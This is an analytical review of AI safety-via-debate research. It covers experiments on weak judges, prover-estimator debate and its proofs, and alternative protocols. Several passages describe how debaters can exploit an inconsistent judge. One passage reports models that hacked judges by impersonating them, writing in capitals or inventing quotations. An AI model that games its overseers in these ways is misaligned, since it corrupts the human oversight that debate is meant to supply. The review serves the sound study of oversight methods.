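Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested models without optimising them and found no benefit from rebuttals. Their critic could agree or disagree with a solution. In one test, Qwen3.5-122B debated programming solutions and Qwen3.5-35B judged them. The judge scored 0.833 after a full debate and 0.846 after only the solution and the first critique. A perfect score is 1, and recognising correct solutions counts as much as recognising incorrect ones.

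This judge seemed to adopt the critic's opinion without checking it. Its recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may occur because critics make mistakes on harder questions. But if a judge accepts nearly any objection, a debater has little need to look for the subclaim the judge doubts.

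The extra rounds in these studies let the debaters say more about the same solution but didn't split it into smaller claims, so the mixed results don't show whether deeper recursive debates would help.

### How people's beliefs change

Experiments with people have recorded beliefs more fully, but have not trained anyone to exploit them. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 participants 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants gave a probability at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

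The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. About 74% of participants' final answers were correct, the same share as if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The questions didn't improve accuracy overall. Experts who reviewed the questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. The questions influenced which parts of an answer people examined, as branch choice does in a debate, but they weren't chosen to win a debate, and the participants still judged the whole answer.

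Confirmation bias could make a debate judge more consistent but no more accurate. If Q believes the deployment is safe and so looks for reasons to accept Y2, Q's credence in Y2 may rise toward Q's credence in X. The two credences would then conflict less, even if the change does break another service.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to measuring linked beliefs in a debate. The study tested 507 human judges on scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific statement about each topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve.

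Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement changed people's views on a related one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. They say the benefit transfers, but their test gave a p-value of 1.0, so it provides no statistical evidence of a change. Even a clear failure to transfer wouldn't prove that people's views were incoherent, because neither statement implies the other.

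### What the debaters could choose

Of these experiments, only Barnes and Christiano's debates let debaters influence which branch was chosen. In the studies by Kenton, Wells, Arcadia Alignment and Elasky, the critic could attack any step, but the judge ruled on the whole solution. The studies by Carro et al. and Liu et al. fixed the disputed statements in advance, and the main study by Recchia et al. had no debate.

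The models in these studies mostly hacked the judge in ways that don't depend on inconsistency, such as impersonating the judge, writing in capitals or inventing a quotation. These tactics can win on a single claim even if the judge's other credences are consistent with each other. The results make it more plausible that training would also teach debaters to exploit inconsistency, but they don't show how often debaters could do so or how much they would gain.

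### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could run a direct test on code changes in which they have planted faults, so that they know whether X, Y1 and Y2 are true. They would fix the split in advance and write both sides' arguments about each subclaim. Bob could then gain only from his choice of branch, not from better wording or a clever split.

Before any debate, the researchers would ask separate copies of a model judge for its credences in X, Y1 and Y2. Some apparent conflicts are noise, so they should use one set of answers to find conflicts and a second set to measure them. They would ask for the credences again after the arguments.

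The comparison must also hold the judge's accuracy fixed, because Bob will usually do better against a less accurate judge. Suppose a coherent judge and an incoherent judge each judge debates about 100 safe changes. X, Y1 and Y2 are always true, so every win for Bob is an error. Each judge uses the same cut-off for all three statements and rejects X 40 times, Y1 20 times and Y2 40 times.

The judges differ only in which mistakes occur together. Both judges reject X and Y2 on the same 40 changes, and each rejects Y1 on 20 changes. The coherent judge's 20 are among those 40, but the incoherent judge's 20 are other changes, on which it accepts X.

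| How the debate reaches a ruling | Bob's wins, coherent judge | Bob's wins, incoherent judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rules on X | 40 | 40 |
| A coin flip picks Y1 or Y2 | 30 on average | 30 on average |
| Bob always contests Y2 | 40 | 40 |
| Bob picks, knowing how the judge will rule | 40 | 60 |
| Alice picks, knowing how the judge will rule | 20 | 0 |

A coherent judge rejects X whenever it rejects one of its parts, so Bob can't win more than 40 debates against it by choosing which subclaim to contest. He wins 20 more against the incoherent judge, but only if he can predict its ruling in each case. Alice can also use the inconsistency when she chooses the subclaim. Experimenters who found this pattern could attribute the difference to the conflict between credences, because both judges are equally accurate on every statement.

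The important question is whether Bob gains more from choosing well against the incoherent judge than against the coherent one, and whether that gain grows with the number of changes on which the incoherent judge accepts X but rejects a part of it. Comparing his informed choices with random ones would not be enough, because even against the coherent judge, choosing well wins him 40 debates instead of 30.

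The researchers should also include unsafe changes to learn whether Bob looks for faults or for the judge's doubts. If Y1 is false but the judge doubts Y2, Bob will contest Y1 if he is looking for faults and Y2 if he is looking for the judge's doubts. They could then train Bob on wins alone, without showing him the recorded credences, and see whether he shifts from contesting Y1 to contesting Y2. A separate group of debates could let one side choose whether to stop at X, which is the choice that matters with Judge P.

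Detecting a difference between win rates of 60% and 40% would take about 95 debates per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a difference between 45% and 40% would take about 1,500 per group, which is practical with model judges but expensive with people. Liu and colleagues asked each person to judge one debate, and even with 369 people their 95% interval was more than 11 percentage points wide.

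If the judges were people, researchers would also have to select claims by the average credences of separate groups, and those averages can hide conflicts among an individual judge's credences. The experiment would therefore be easiest to run with models first.

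## Prover-estimator debate: moving the probabilities from the judge to a debater

In the experiments so far, debaters gained by learning what a fixed judge would accept. Prover-estimator debate gives them less to learn, because a person rules only once, at the leaf where the debate ends. One of the debaters, the *estimator*, gives the probabilities for every claim before that. It loses reward if these probabilities conflict, so it is trained to make them consistent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents the protocol as a response to obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the false subclaim. The protocol also changes how much damage an inconsistent judge can do.

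### One debate, step by step

Alice is the *prover*, who splits claims and chooses the branch, and Bob is the estimator. In the July 2026 version of the paper, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". The protocol draws a "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
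3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
4. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
5. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false, like the four-row table in the deployment example.
6. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and works out whether it would make the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
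7. Alice picks a subclaim to continue on. Bob's distribution already fixes its probability, and steps 3 to 6 repeat with that subclaim as the current claim.
8. When the debate reaches a leaf, a person rules on it, and Bob's last probability is compared with the ruling instead of with a draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

r^k · A · (M(z) − p).

Here *k* is the number of splits left before the leaf. It falls from *d*, the depth of the debate, to 0. The number *r* is between 0 and 1, so r^k makes later rounds worth more than earlier ones. *A* is the direction Alice named, with +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The combination drawn from Bob's distribution is *z*, and M(z) is 1 if it makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, *p* is the probability Bob gave the claim before Alice split it.

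At the leaf, the human ruling (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces M(z). The opening reward is r^(d+1) if the draw matches Alice's answer. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's, so he loses a little even when both are right, and he plays well by losing as little as possible.

### What conflicting estimates cost

Suppose the code change is safe, so X, Y1 and Y2 are all true, and the person would rule correctly on either subclaim. The debate has one split, so *d* is 1, and *r* is 1/2. If Bob is certain of all three claims, Alice has nothing to correct and earns only the opening reward of 1/4.

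Now suppose Bob has the same credences as Judge Q, who gave 0.7 to X, 0.9 to Y1 and 0.4 to Y2. A single distribution with 0.4 for Y2 can't give X more than 0.4, so Bob's second statement must conflict with his first. Say his distribution gives X 0.35. Alice knows that X is true and says that 0.7 is too low, then takes the debate to Y2 and says that 0.4 is too low.

| Alice's expected reward | Bob certain of all three | Bob with Q's credences |
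|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| Round on X | 0 | −0.175 |
| Ruling on Y2 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.600 |

Alice loses the round on X, because Bob's new distribution moves away from the truth, but she more than recovers the loss at the leaf. If she had foreseen the conflict, she could have called 0.7 too high and earned 0.175 in that round instead of losing it, for a total of 0.95. A Bob with Judge P's credences would also lose, because his 0.3 for X is at least 0.3 below any probability consistent with his two credences of 0.8. A prover who calls it too low therefore expects to earn at least 0.3 × r^k. A trader could turn these same gaps into a Dutch book.

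In the earlier debates, Q's conflict let Bob defeat a true claim by contesting Y2. In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't choose the branch, and nobody asks the human judge for a credence in X. The conflicting credences belong to a debater, who loses reward because of them and can change through training. The human judge is not rewarded either way and, in Q's case, would bring the same conflict to the next debate.

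Until training removes the conflict, Bob also rewards a dishonest prover. Suppose Y2 is false and Alice still answers "yes", the change is safe. She expects 0.175 from the opening, 0.175 for calling Bob's 0.7 too high and 0.4 for calling his estimate of Y2 too high, for a total of 0.75. If she truthfully answered "no", she would get only 0.075 from the opening and 0.65 in total, so training with this Bob teaches her to give the wrong answer. With a Bob who correctly gives X a probability of 0, "yes" earns her nothing and "no" earns 0.25. The protocol therefore depends on training the estimator well enough. A conflict the prover can predict reduces Bob's reward enough that training should push him strongly to remove it.

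Since Bob states a whole distribution, his probabilities for Y1 and Y2 can't conflict within a round, only between one round and the next. Each debate still checks a single path, but Alice chooses it after seeing Bob's distribution, so he can't make his estimates consistent only on the branch she will take.

### Stability

An honest prover needs to find errors in Bob's probabilities that she can exploit, which is hard if a large error about a claim can come from tiny errors about its subclaims. The paper therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's correct answer is 1 or 0, and Bob's probability for each subclaim is within *e* of that answer. The split into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if the probability that his distribution implies for the claim is then always within ρ × *e* of the claim's correct answer, however his errors on the subclaims are correlated.

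A conjunction of *q* true subclaims has a ρ of *q*. If Bob gives each one a probability of 1 − *e* and never lets two of them be false together, the probability that all are true is 1 − *qe*. It can't be lower, because a conclusion's uncertainty never exceeds the total uncertainty of its premises. If one subclaim is false, the conjunction is much more stable. Bob gives the false subclaim a probability of at most *e*, so he can't give the conjunction more than *e*.

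The paper's example of a stable split is a majority vote. Suppose a claim rests on eight pieces of evidence, and at least six of them agree with the correct answer. To reverse the majority, a combination drawn from Bob's distribution would have to be wrong about at least two of the eight, or a quarter. On average it is wrong about at most a share *e* of the pieces, so the probability that it is wrong about a quarter or more is at most 4*e*. A higher probability would push the average above *e*. This gives a ρ of 4, and the same calculation works for 80 pieces or 800.

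Any split whose answer depends on its subclaims has a ρ of at least 1, because Bob can always put a probability of *e* on a combination that reverses the answer and the rest on the correct one. He is then wrong by at most *e* about each subclaim and by exactly *e* about the claim.

The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ, so rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each step toward the leaf. The deployment example used 1/2 because X is a conjunction of two subclaims. As the next calculation shows, an honest prover with a stable argument can count on at least r^(d+1), which falls quickly as ρ rises:

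| Every split in a debate of depth 3 | ρ | Leaves | Honest prover's guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 2 | 2 | 8 | 1/16 |
| Majority of 8, at least 6 in agreement | 4 | 512 | 1/256 |
| Conjunction of 8 | 8 | 512 | 1/4,096 |

For a conjunction, the guaranteed reward is smaller than 1 divided by the number of leaves, which is about the chance that a debater picking branches at random would find a single false leaf. The protocol's advantage over random checking comes from splits where ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

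### Why an honest prover gets paid

The paper calls this half of the guarantee *completeness*. Alice's strategy is to answer truthfully, split each claim in a stable way, name the true direction of Bob's error and continue with the subclaim where his error is largest. In a debate of depth 3, e₃ is the size of Bob's error about the original claim, e₂ is the size of his error about the subclaim Alice picks next, and so on down to e₀ at the leaf.

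In each round, Alice gains from Bob's error about the current claim, but she may lose up to ρ times his largest error about the subclaims, because his new distribution may also be wrong. With a ρ of 2, her expected rewards are at least:

- Opening: (1 − e₃) / 16
- Round 3: (e₃ − 2e₂) / 8
- Round 2: (e₂ − 2e₁) / 4
- Round 1: (e₁ − 2e₀) / 2
- Human ruling: e₀

The possible loss in each round equals the gain in the next one. Everything cancels except e₃/8 and the opening reward, so Alice's total is at least 1/16 + e₃/16. If Bob starts with the correct probability, she earns 1/16. If his first estimate is off by 0.5, she earns at least 3/32, and he loses an extra 1/32 because of the misstatement.

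Bob can't avoid the extra penalty by hiding his error lower in the tree. Suppose X is a conjunction at every level and all eight leaves are true, but Bob starts by giving X a probability of 0.5. He then keeps each round consistent with the previous one by dividing his doubt among the subclaims and assigning zero probability to any two of them being false together.

| Stage | Bob's probability for the current claim | His probability for each subclaim | Alice's expected reward |
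|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.5 | | 1/32 |
| Round 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| Human ruling | 0.9375 | | 1/16 |

Alice again earns 3/32. Bob's error halves at each level, but the reward for exposing it doubles. If he had admitted the truth in round 3 by giving every subclaim a probability of 1, Alice would have earned 1/16 in that round and 1/32 from the opening, the same total.

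The argument also requires Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, because otherwise she couldn't tell where Bob's error is largest. The paper calls a question that meets this condition *provable* by the prover. Bob can't push an honest Alice's expected reward below r^(d+1), however much he can compute.

### Why a dishonest prover can't profit

The other half, *soundness*, has to hold even if Alice's argument is unstable and neither debater can tell whether its subclaims are true. Suppose she claims Y2, that the change breaks no other service, and splits it into ten subclaims, one per service. Both debaters know that exactly one service breaks, but neither can tell which.

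Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick the broken service and would usually fail. Here he gives Y2 a probability of 0, then describes what he knows as ten equally likely combinations, each with one broken service. Each service therefore has a 0.9 probability of working, and Y2 is false in every combination, so his probabilities are consistent. Alice now has to choose a service and say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 when the service works, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it doesn't. Her expected reward is zero, and saying 0.9 is too high does no better.

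The joint distribution matters because Bob's estimates would have implied a probability of about 0.35 for Y2 if he had treated the ten services as independent. Alice could then have called his estimate of 0 too low and collected 0.35 × r^k, even though her claim was false.

The general proof shows that for any fixed Alice, some Bob can give estimates that she can't distinguish from the correct answers on average over the questions. Bob starts by giving every combination the same probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy gives noticeably different average results for Bob's estimates and the correct answers, the proof adjusts his estimates to reduce the difference. Each adjustment brings them closer to the truth, so the number of adjustments is limited. This is *online gradient descent*, a standard way of correcting predictions in small steps. Alice's reward in any round after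 the opening is itself such a test, so once no test shows a noticeable difference, her reward can't average much above zero in any of those rounds.

She can still collect the opening reward, but only when her answer matches Bob's. The resulting bound is

Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) × r^(d+1) + η,

where η is an allowance for the small differences her tests could still miss. With a ρ of 2 and a depth of 3, an Alice who is right 60% of the time averages at most 0.0375 plus η, against at least 0.0625 for an Alice who is always right and always has a stable argument. When both are playing as well as they can, the share of questions she gets wrong can be at most η divided by r^(d+1). To keep it below 1% in this case, η has to be 1/1,600 or less.

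Bob's strategy needs a circuit, a network of simple computing steps, of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where *n* is the length of the question and each step may consult Alice's strategy. The size depends on Alice's own abilities and not on how hard the subclaims are, which is how the protocol avoids asking Bob to solve problems that nobody can solve. But it grows exponentially with *q*, the number of subclaims in a split, because Bob has to keep track of 2^q combinations. With two subclaims, 2^(3q) is 64. With the eight pieces of evidence in the majority vote it is about 17 million, so a designer can't buy stability cheaply by adding more evidence to each split.

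Even for the debate with eight leaves, setting η to 1/1,600 makes the expression about 3 billion times *n*, ignoring the constant hidden by the O, while a person could check all eight leaves directly. The bound describes how the estimator's work grows for much larger arguments, and it doesn't predict how much work a real estimator would need to do.

The construction also cannot be carried out, because each shift uses the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, so training would have to find him by other means. Since the proof builds Bob in response to a particular Alice, training should approximate a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In practice, Bob has to adapt each time Alice changes.

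Bob must also be able to know what Alice knows. A commenter on the forum post summarising the work asked what happens if Alice can see the flaw in her argument and Bob can't. Irving answered that, in the proof, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as when both are copies of one model. He added that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, there would probably be arguments that she could navigate but Bob couldn't defend against.

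### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had a different definition of stability that made its main theorem wrong. That definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each subclaim given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. The corrected definition instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

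The two definitions can give very different results if Bob's errors occur together. Suppose a claim holds if most of eight subclaims are true, and all eight are. If Bob gives each subclaim a conditional probability of at least 0.9 whatever the earlier answers were, the probability that at least five are true is more than 0.99. His error about the claim is then about a twentieth of his error about a subclaim. But he could instead give a probability of 0.9 to all eight being true and 0.1 to all eight being false. Each subclaim would still have an overall probability of 0.9, but so would the claim, and his error about the claim would be as large as his error about a subclaim.

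Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained the first version using the more favourable case, where errors shrink from subclaims to main claim. In their description of a stable argument, a Bob who gives each subclaim 90% should give the main claim, say, 95%. Under the corrected definition, errors may stay the same size or grow by a factor of ρ, and the reward ratio has to make up for the growth.

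The correction affects completeness more than soundness. Bob can hold down a dishonest prover's rewards whether or not her argument is stable. The paper concludes that the protocol is safe to use even when nobody is sure that stable arguments exist, because without them it will reject some true claims but won't reward false ones. This assumes that Bob is trained well enough to behave as the proof requires.

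### Inconsistent rulings at the leaves

Having Bob assign the intermediate probabilities doesn't correct mistakes by the judge who rules at the end. The theorem still treats the judge's rulings on leaves as the truth, so if Judge Q rejects Y2, an honest Alice says that the change is unsafe, and the protocol rewards her even if every service still works.

Conflicts between leaves also remain. In an earlier example, a judge accepted three statements about which services use the new field name, although at most two of them could be true. Suppose Alice's claim needs all three, so that *r* is 1/3. If Bob reports his actual beliefs, he gives the claim probability 0 and each statement 2/3. Alice can then take any of the statements to the judge, say that 2/3 is too low, and earn 1/3 when the judge accepts it. If Bob instead predicts the judge's verdicts and gives all three statements probability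 1, he loses only the opening reward of 1/9. Training would therefore teach Bob to copy the judge's inconsistency and Alice to defend a claim that can't be true.

The protocol does enforce one kind of consistency at the leaf. The human sees evidence there from a copy of Alice that knows nothing about the rest of the debate. Alice can't adjust this evidence to suit the path the debate has taken, so all her leaf evidence has to come from one underlying argument. This restricts the prover but doesn't change the judge's rulings.

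In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated claims with positive sentiment as probable and claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Bob could try to predict the human probabilities, but these needn't be consistent with each other. Alice could therefore write subclaims that make Bob lose either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting himself.

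Judge Q's numbers show how the trap works if the person reports credences and Alice can choose whether the debate ends at X or at Y2. Ignoring the weights r^k, suppose Bob gives X a probability of *p*. If Alice ends the debate at X, she can gain 0.7 − *p*. If she splits X and goes on to Y2, Bob has to come down from *p* to 0.4 at some point, either by contradicting his estimate for X or by disagreeing with Q at the leaf, and she can gain *p* − 0.4. The two amounts always add up to 0.3, so even if Bob picks the midpoint of 0.55, he loses 0.15 either way, whether or not the change is safe.

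The theorem excludes this case by assuming a fixed way of deriving every answer from the leaves. The published protocol also fixes the depth, so Alice can't end the debate at X. But she still writes the subclaims, and a person's rulings may support one answer when the claim is split one way and the opposite answer when it is split another way.

Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem and considered it external to the protocol. Like Buhl and colleagues, he treated debate as a shortcut for a full process that consults people at every leaf, and human bias can make that process fail even without debate. He thought a better protocol might withstand some kinds of systematic error. One pressing case he gave was using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people tend to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

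### Beth Barnes's criticism

Barnes, whose experiments with Christiano had revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on the post. But she thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected a later version to change it. The July 2026 version has the same title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem under certain stability assumptions.

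Her main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account of the problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same to the judge.

The physics arguments from that project illustrate the point. Suppose Alice has an honest argument with 30 claims, all of which must be true, and the designer has set ρ at 4. With a single split, a stable argument would guarantee her 1/16, or about 0.063. Bob falsely gives her conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the 30 claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 29/30, and his estimates are consistent. Alice takes one claim to the person, who accepts it, and she earns 1/30, or about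 0.033, which is about half of what a stable argument would guarantee. If people rejected true claims more than one time in 30, she would lose on average.

If the argument had contained one hidden mistake, an honest Bob would have given the same estimates. A designer could set ρ at 30 to accommodate the argument, but the guaranteed reward would then fall to 1/900.

Barnes saw two broad ways around the problem of obfuscated arguments. They might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for anything they know. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have used more independent lines of evidence. Or a better protocol might separate arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was from those in which they wouldn't. For example, a long mathematical proof can fail if any step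 is wrong and still be easy for an expert to check, because the expert can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right.

Irving agreed and said that the UK's AI Security Institute, where he then worked, hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets designed to reveal obfuscation, because most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-informed judges and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

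Jacob Pfau, who also worked on debate at the institute, asked why she was doubtful. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a threat only to honest arguments, so the soundness result would not be new to her, or that she might think proving a small enough Bob exists is too weak a result. Barnes confirmed that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

Barnes read the first version of the stability condition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which would rule out any conjunction and any proof that needs all of its steps. The corrected version is formally less strict, since it allows a conjunction with a large ρ, but the tiny rewards in the example above come from the same weakness.

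Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They left open whether stability is possible under weaker assumptions and how often independent evidence can be found in practice. Somebody would also have to judge whether the evidence is independent, and a judge can get this wrong, as the one who counted the doubt about one test environment twice did. If three reports that the deployment is safe all rely on the same faulty test, a majority vote among them only appears stable.

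### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in a game of this kind. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate's top-level claim was that a given answer was correct. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human at the leaves, and a majority vote over several checks decided each ruling.

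Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three complete debates per question in each batch. The researchers updated Bob every iteration to reduce his *Brier score*, the squared difference between his probability for a subclaim and the oracle's verdict on it. They updated Alice only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning that rewarded her for exposing Bob's errors and leading the debate to correct final answers.

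Neither debater clearly learned anything. Bob's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, fluctuated around 0.6 without a trend, and his Brier score stayed noisy. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The larger one took four days and 200 GB of GPU memory to complete 120 iterations.

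A debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the leaf wasn't directly connected to that subclaim. Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5 throughout, although he had access to the passage. If the subclaims don't bear on the claim, a ruling at the leaf is weak evidence about the answer at the top, and both debaters are learning from a signal close to noise.

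Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't necessarily produce behaviour that models can learn, and that the failures are structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence doesn't settle this. They list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations, and Alice was updated only about 20 times in 100 iterations. They say in the abstract that some agents came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but Alice hardly changed, so she can't have learned much about exploiting them. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the problem that the protocol was meant to solve.

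It also left out the penalty that matters most for inconsistency. In the theoretical game, Bob loses reward when his distribution over the subclaims contradicts his earlier estimate for the claim. Guan and Hou instead trained him on each subclaim separately, against the oracle's verdict. Perfect accuracy would have made his estimates consistent, but his accuracy was about 0.6, and nothing else in his training pushed them toward consistency. Whether penalizing such contradictions would make a trained estimator consistent remains untested.

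## Other protections, tested on the same examples

Most other proposals still have the judge assign the probabilities, but change how the debate picks a branch, what the debaters have to state, or how the protocol uses the judge's answers. Alice again defends X ("this code change is safe to deploy"), Bob attacks it, and the judge accepts a claim if its probability is above 0.5. Judges P and Q are good tests because they fail in different ways. Q gives 0.9 to Y1, 0.4 to Y2 and 0.7 to X, so the winner depends on which subclaim comes up. P gives 0.8 to each subclaim and 0.3 to X, so the winner depends on whether the debate stops at X.

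### Random branch choice

Drawing the branch at random stops either debater from choosing it. If a coin flip selects the subclaim, Alice wins before Judge Q when it selects Y1 and Bob wins when it selects Y2, whether or not the change is safe. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, 40 of them safe, the coin would give 50 correct verdicts on average. Bob's policy of always contesting Y2 gave 60, but only because most of those changes were unsafe. The coin removes Bob's reason to study Q's doubts, but it doesn't reward either debater for being right. Before Judge P, the coin makes no difference because Alice wins on both subclaims.

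Random choice rarely finds an isolated flaw. If one of *n* leaves is false, a debate that draws one leaf at random finds it with probability 1/*n*. Ten rounds of splitting in Barnes and Christiano's logic example produce 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false. The chance of finding it is 63% after 1,024 independent draws and reaches 95% after about 3,070. Barnes and Christiano point out that a designer who can check that many steps doesn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws. They conclude that random search works only for arguments that are small, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

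Ordinary judge error makes the search even harder. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, a flawless argument with 1,024 leaves loses 1.0% of its debates, and an argument of the same size with one false leaf loses 1.1%.

Alice can also influence a random draw through the shape of her argument. Suppose she splits off one easy leaf at a time, ten times, and puts the false claim at the bottom. The argument has only 11 leaves, but a coin toss at each split reaches the false one in an average of one in 1,024 debates. Weighting each branch by the number of leaves beneath it would fix this, but Alice would have to commit to the whole tree in advance.

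### Paying to continue

Under the later rules of the 2020 project, a debater must give up a small part of its score to continue. This *recursion payment* discourages endless returns to the same question but does much less to prevent steering.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the debater who chooses the branch gives up 0.05 points. Judge Q accepts X, so Bob offers 0.05 points to choose Y2. Alice loses if she doesn't make an offer, so she offers the same to choose Y1. The protocol selects one of them at random, so the result is the same coin flip as before, except that the winner gives up 0.05 points. Before Judge P, Alice gives up 0.05 points to leave X and wins on either subclaim. Bob can also make an offer, but he can't win on either subclaim.

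A larger penalty for moving could deter Bob if the debaters' rewards depended on the judge's credence instead of a win or a loss. Q's credences would give him 0.3 at X and 0.6 at Y2, so a penalty above 0.3 would deter him. But it would also deter an honest Bob whose evidence about the billing service would shift the judge's credence by less than the penalty. With a coherent judge, Bob never gains by moving from a conjunction to one of its parts without new evidence, so even a tiny penalty would be enough. Alice may still gain from such a move, because a coherent judge can give the parts more credence than the whole.

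### Conditional answers and scoring rules

When Alice writes several subclaims, the 2020 rules make both debaters answer each one on the assumption that her earlier answers are right. A designer could question the judge in the same way, asking for the probability of Y1 and then for the probability of Y2 given Y1. These two answers can't contradict each other, because any two numbers between 0 and 1 are consistent. Multiplying them gives the probability of X.

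If Judge P assigns probability 0.8 to Y1 and 0.8 to Y2 given Y1, the implied probability of X is 0.64. P would have given X 0.3 if asked directly. Because no one asks, the record doesn't show the conflict, and no one learns which of P's opinions was mistaken.

Changing the order of the questions can bring the problem back. Suppose Judge Q gives 0.9 to Y1 and 0.6 to Y2 given Y1, which implies 0.54 for X. In the opposite order, Q gives 0.4 to Y2 and 0.95 to Y1 given Y2, which implies 0.38. Alice writes the subclaims, so she would put Y1 first. Conditional questions also become harder to judge as the list grows. For the tenth of ten services, the judge has to assume that the other nine still work.

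Scoring rules address a different fault, exaggeration by the debaters. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater with the better answer simply wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. With logarithmic scores, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 less when it is false, so the honest debater is ahead by 0.086 on average.

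That calculation uses the claim's real probability, but a debate has to use the judge's credence instead. Suppose Y2 is true and Alice gives it a probability of 0.95, while Bob copies Judge Q's 0.4. Bob's score, weighted by Q's credence, is 1.14 higher than Alice's. The rule rewards debaters for accurately predicting Q's credence, including Q's mistakes, so the best reports are 0.7 if the debate ends at X and 0.4 if it ends at Y2. The rule does remove the sharp cut-off, which made even some coherent judges accept every part of a claim but reject the whole.

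### Asking whether the parts support the whole

A dishonest debater can offer subclaims that are all true but leave a misleading impression. If the debate has to continue on one of them, the honest debater has nothing false to contest. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is *meta-debate*, an extra branch at every split where the debaters argue about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. In the deployment debate, they would argue about whether the change is safe if it behaves as specified and breaks no other service.

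Everyone has agreed that X holds exactly when Y1 and Y2 both hold, so a judge who respects the agreement says yes. Bob then loses on all three branches before Judge P, even though P still doubts X. Judge Q also says yes, but Bob can contest Y2 instead of using the extra branch.

A judge may instead answer the meta-question from a general impression of the deployment. P's 0.3 would then decide the extra branch, and Bob could win there, rightly or wrongly. P's answer could still be informative, because if P accepts both subclaims but sincerely doubts that they make the change safe, the agreed definition may have left something out, such as whether engineers can undo the deployment. Someone has to ask P for a reason to find out whether it did.

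### Questioning saved copies

Under the cross-examination rules of Barnes and colleagues, each copy of a debater is taken from the moment the debater wrote the disputed text, so the copy can't adjust its answer to suit the branch chosen later. In trials with people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could stand in for the copy.

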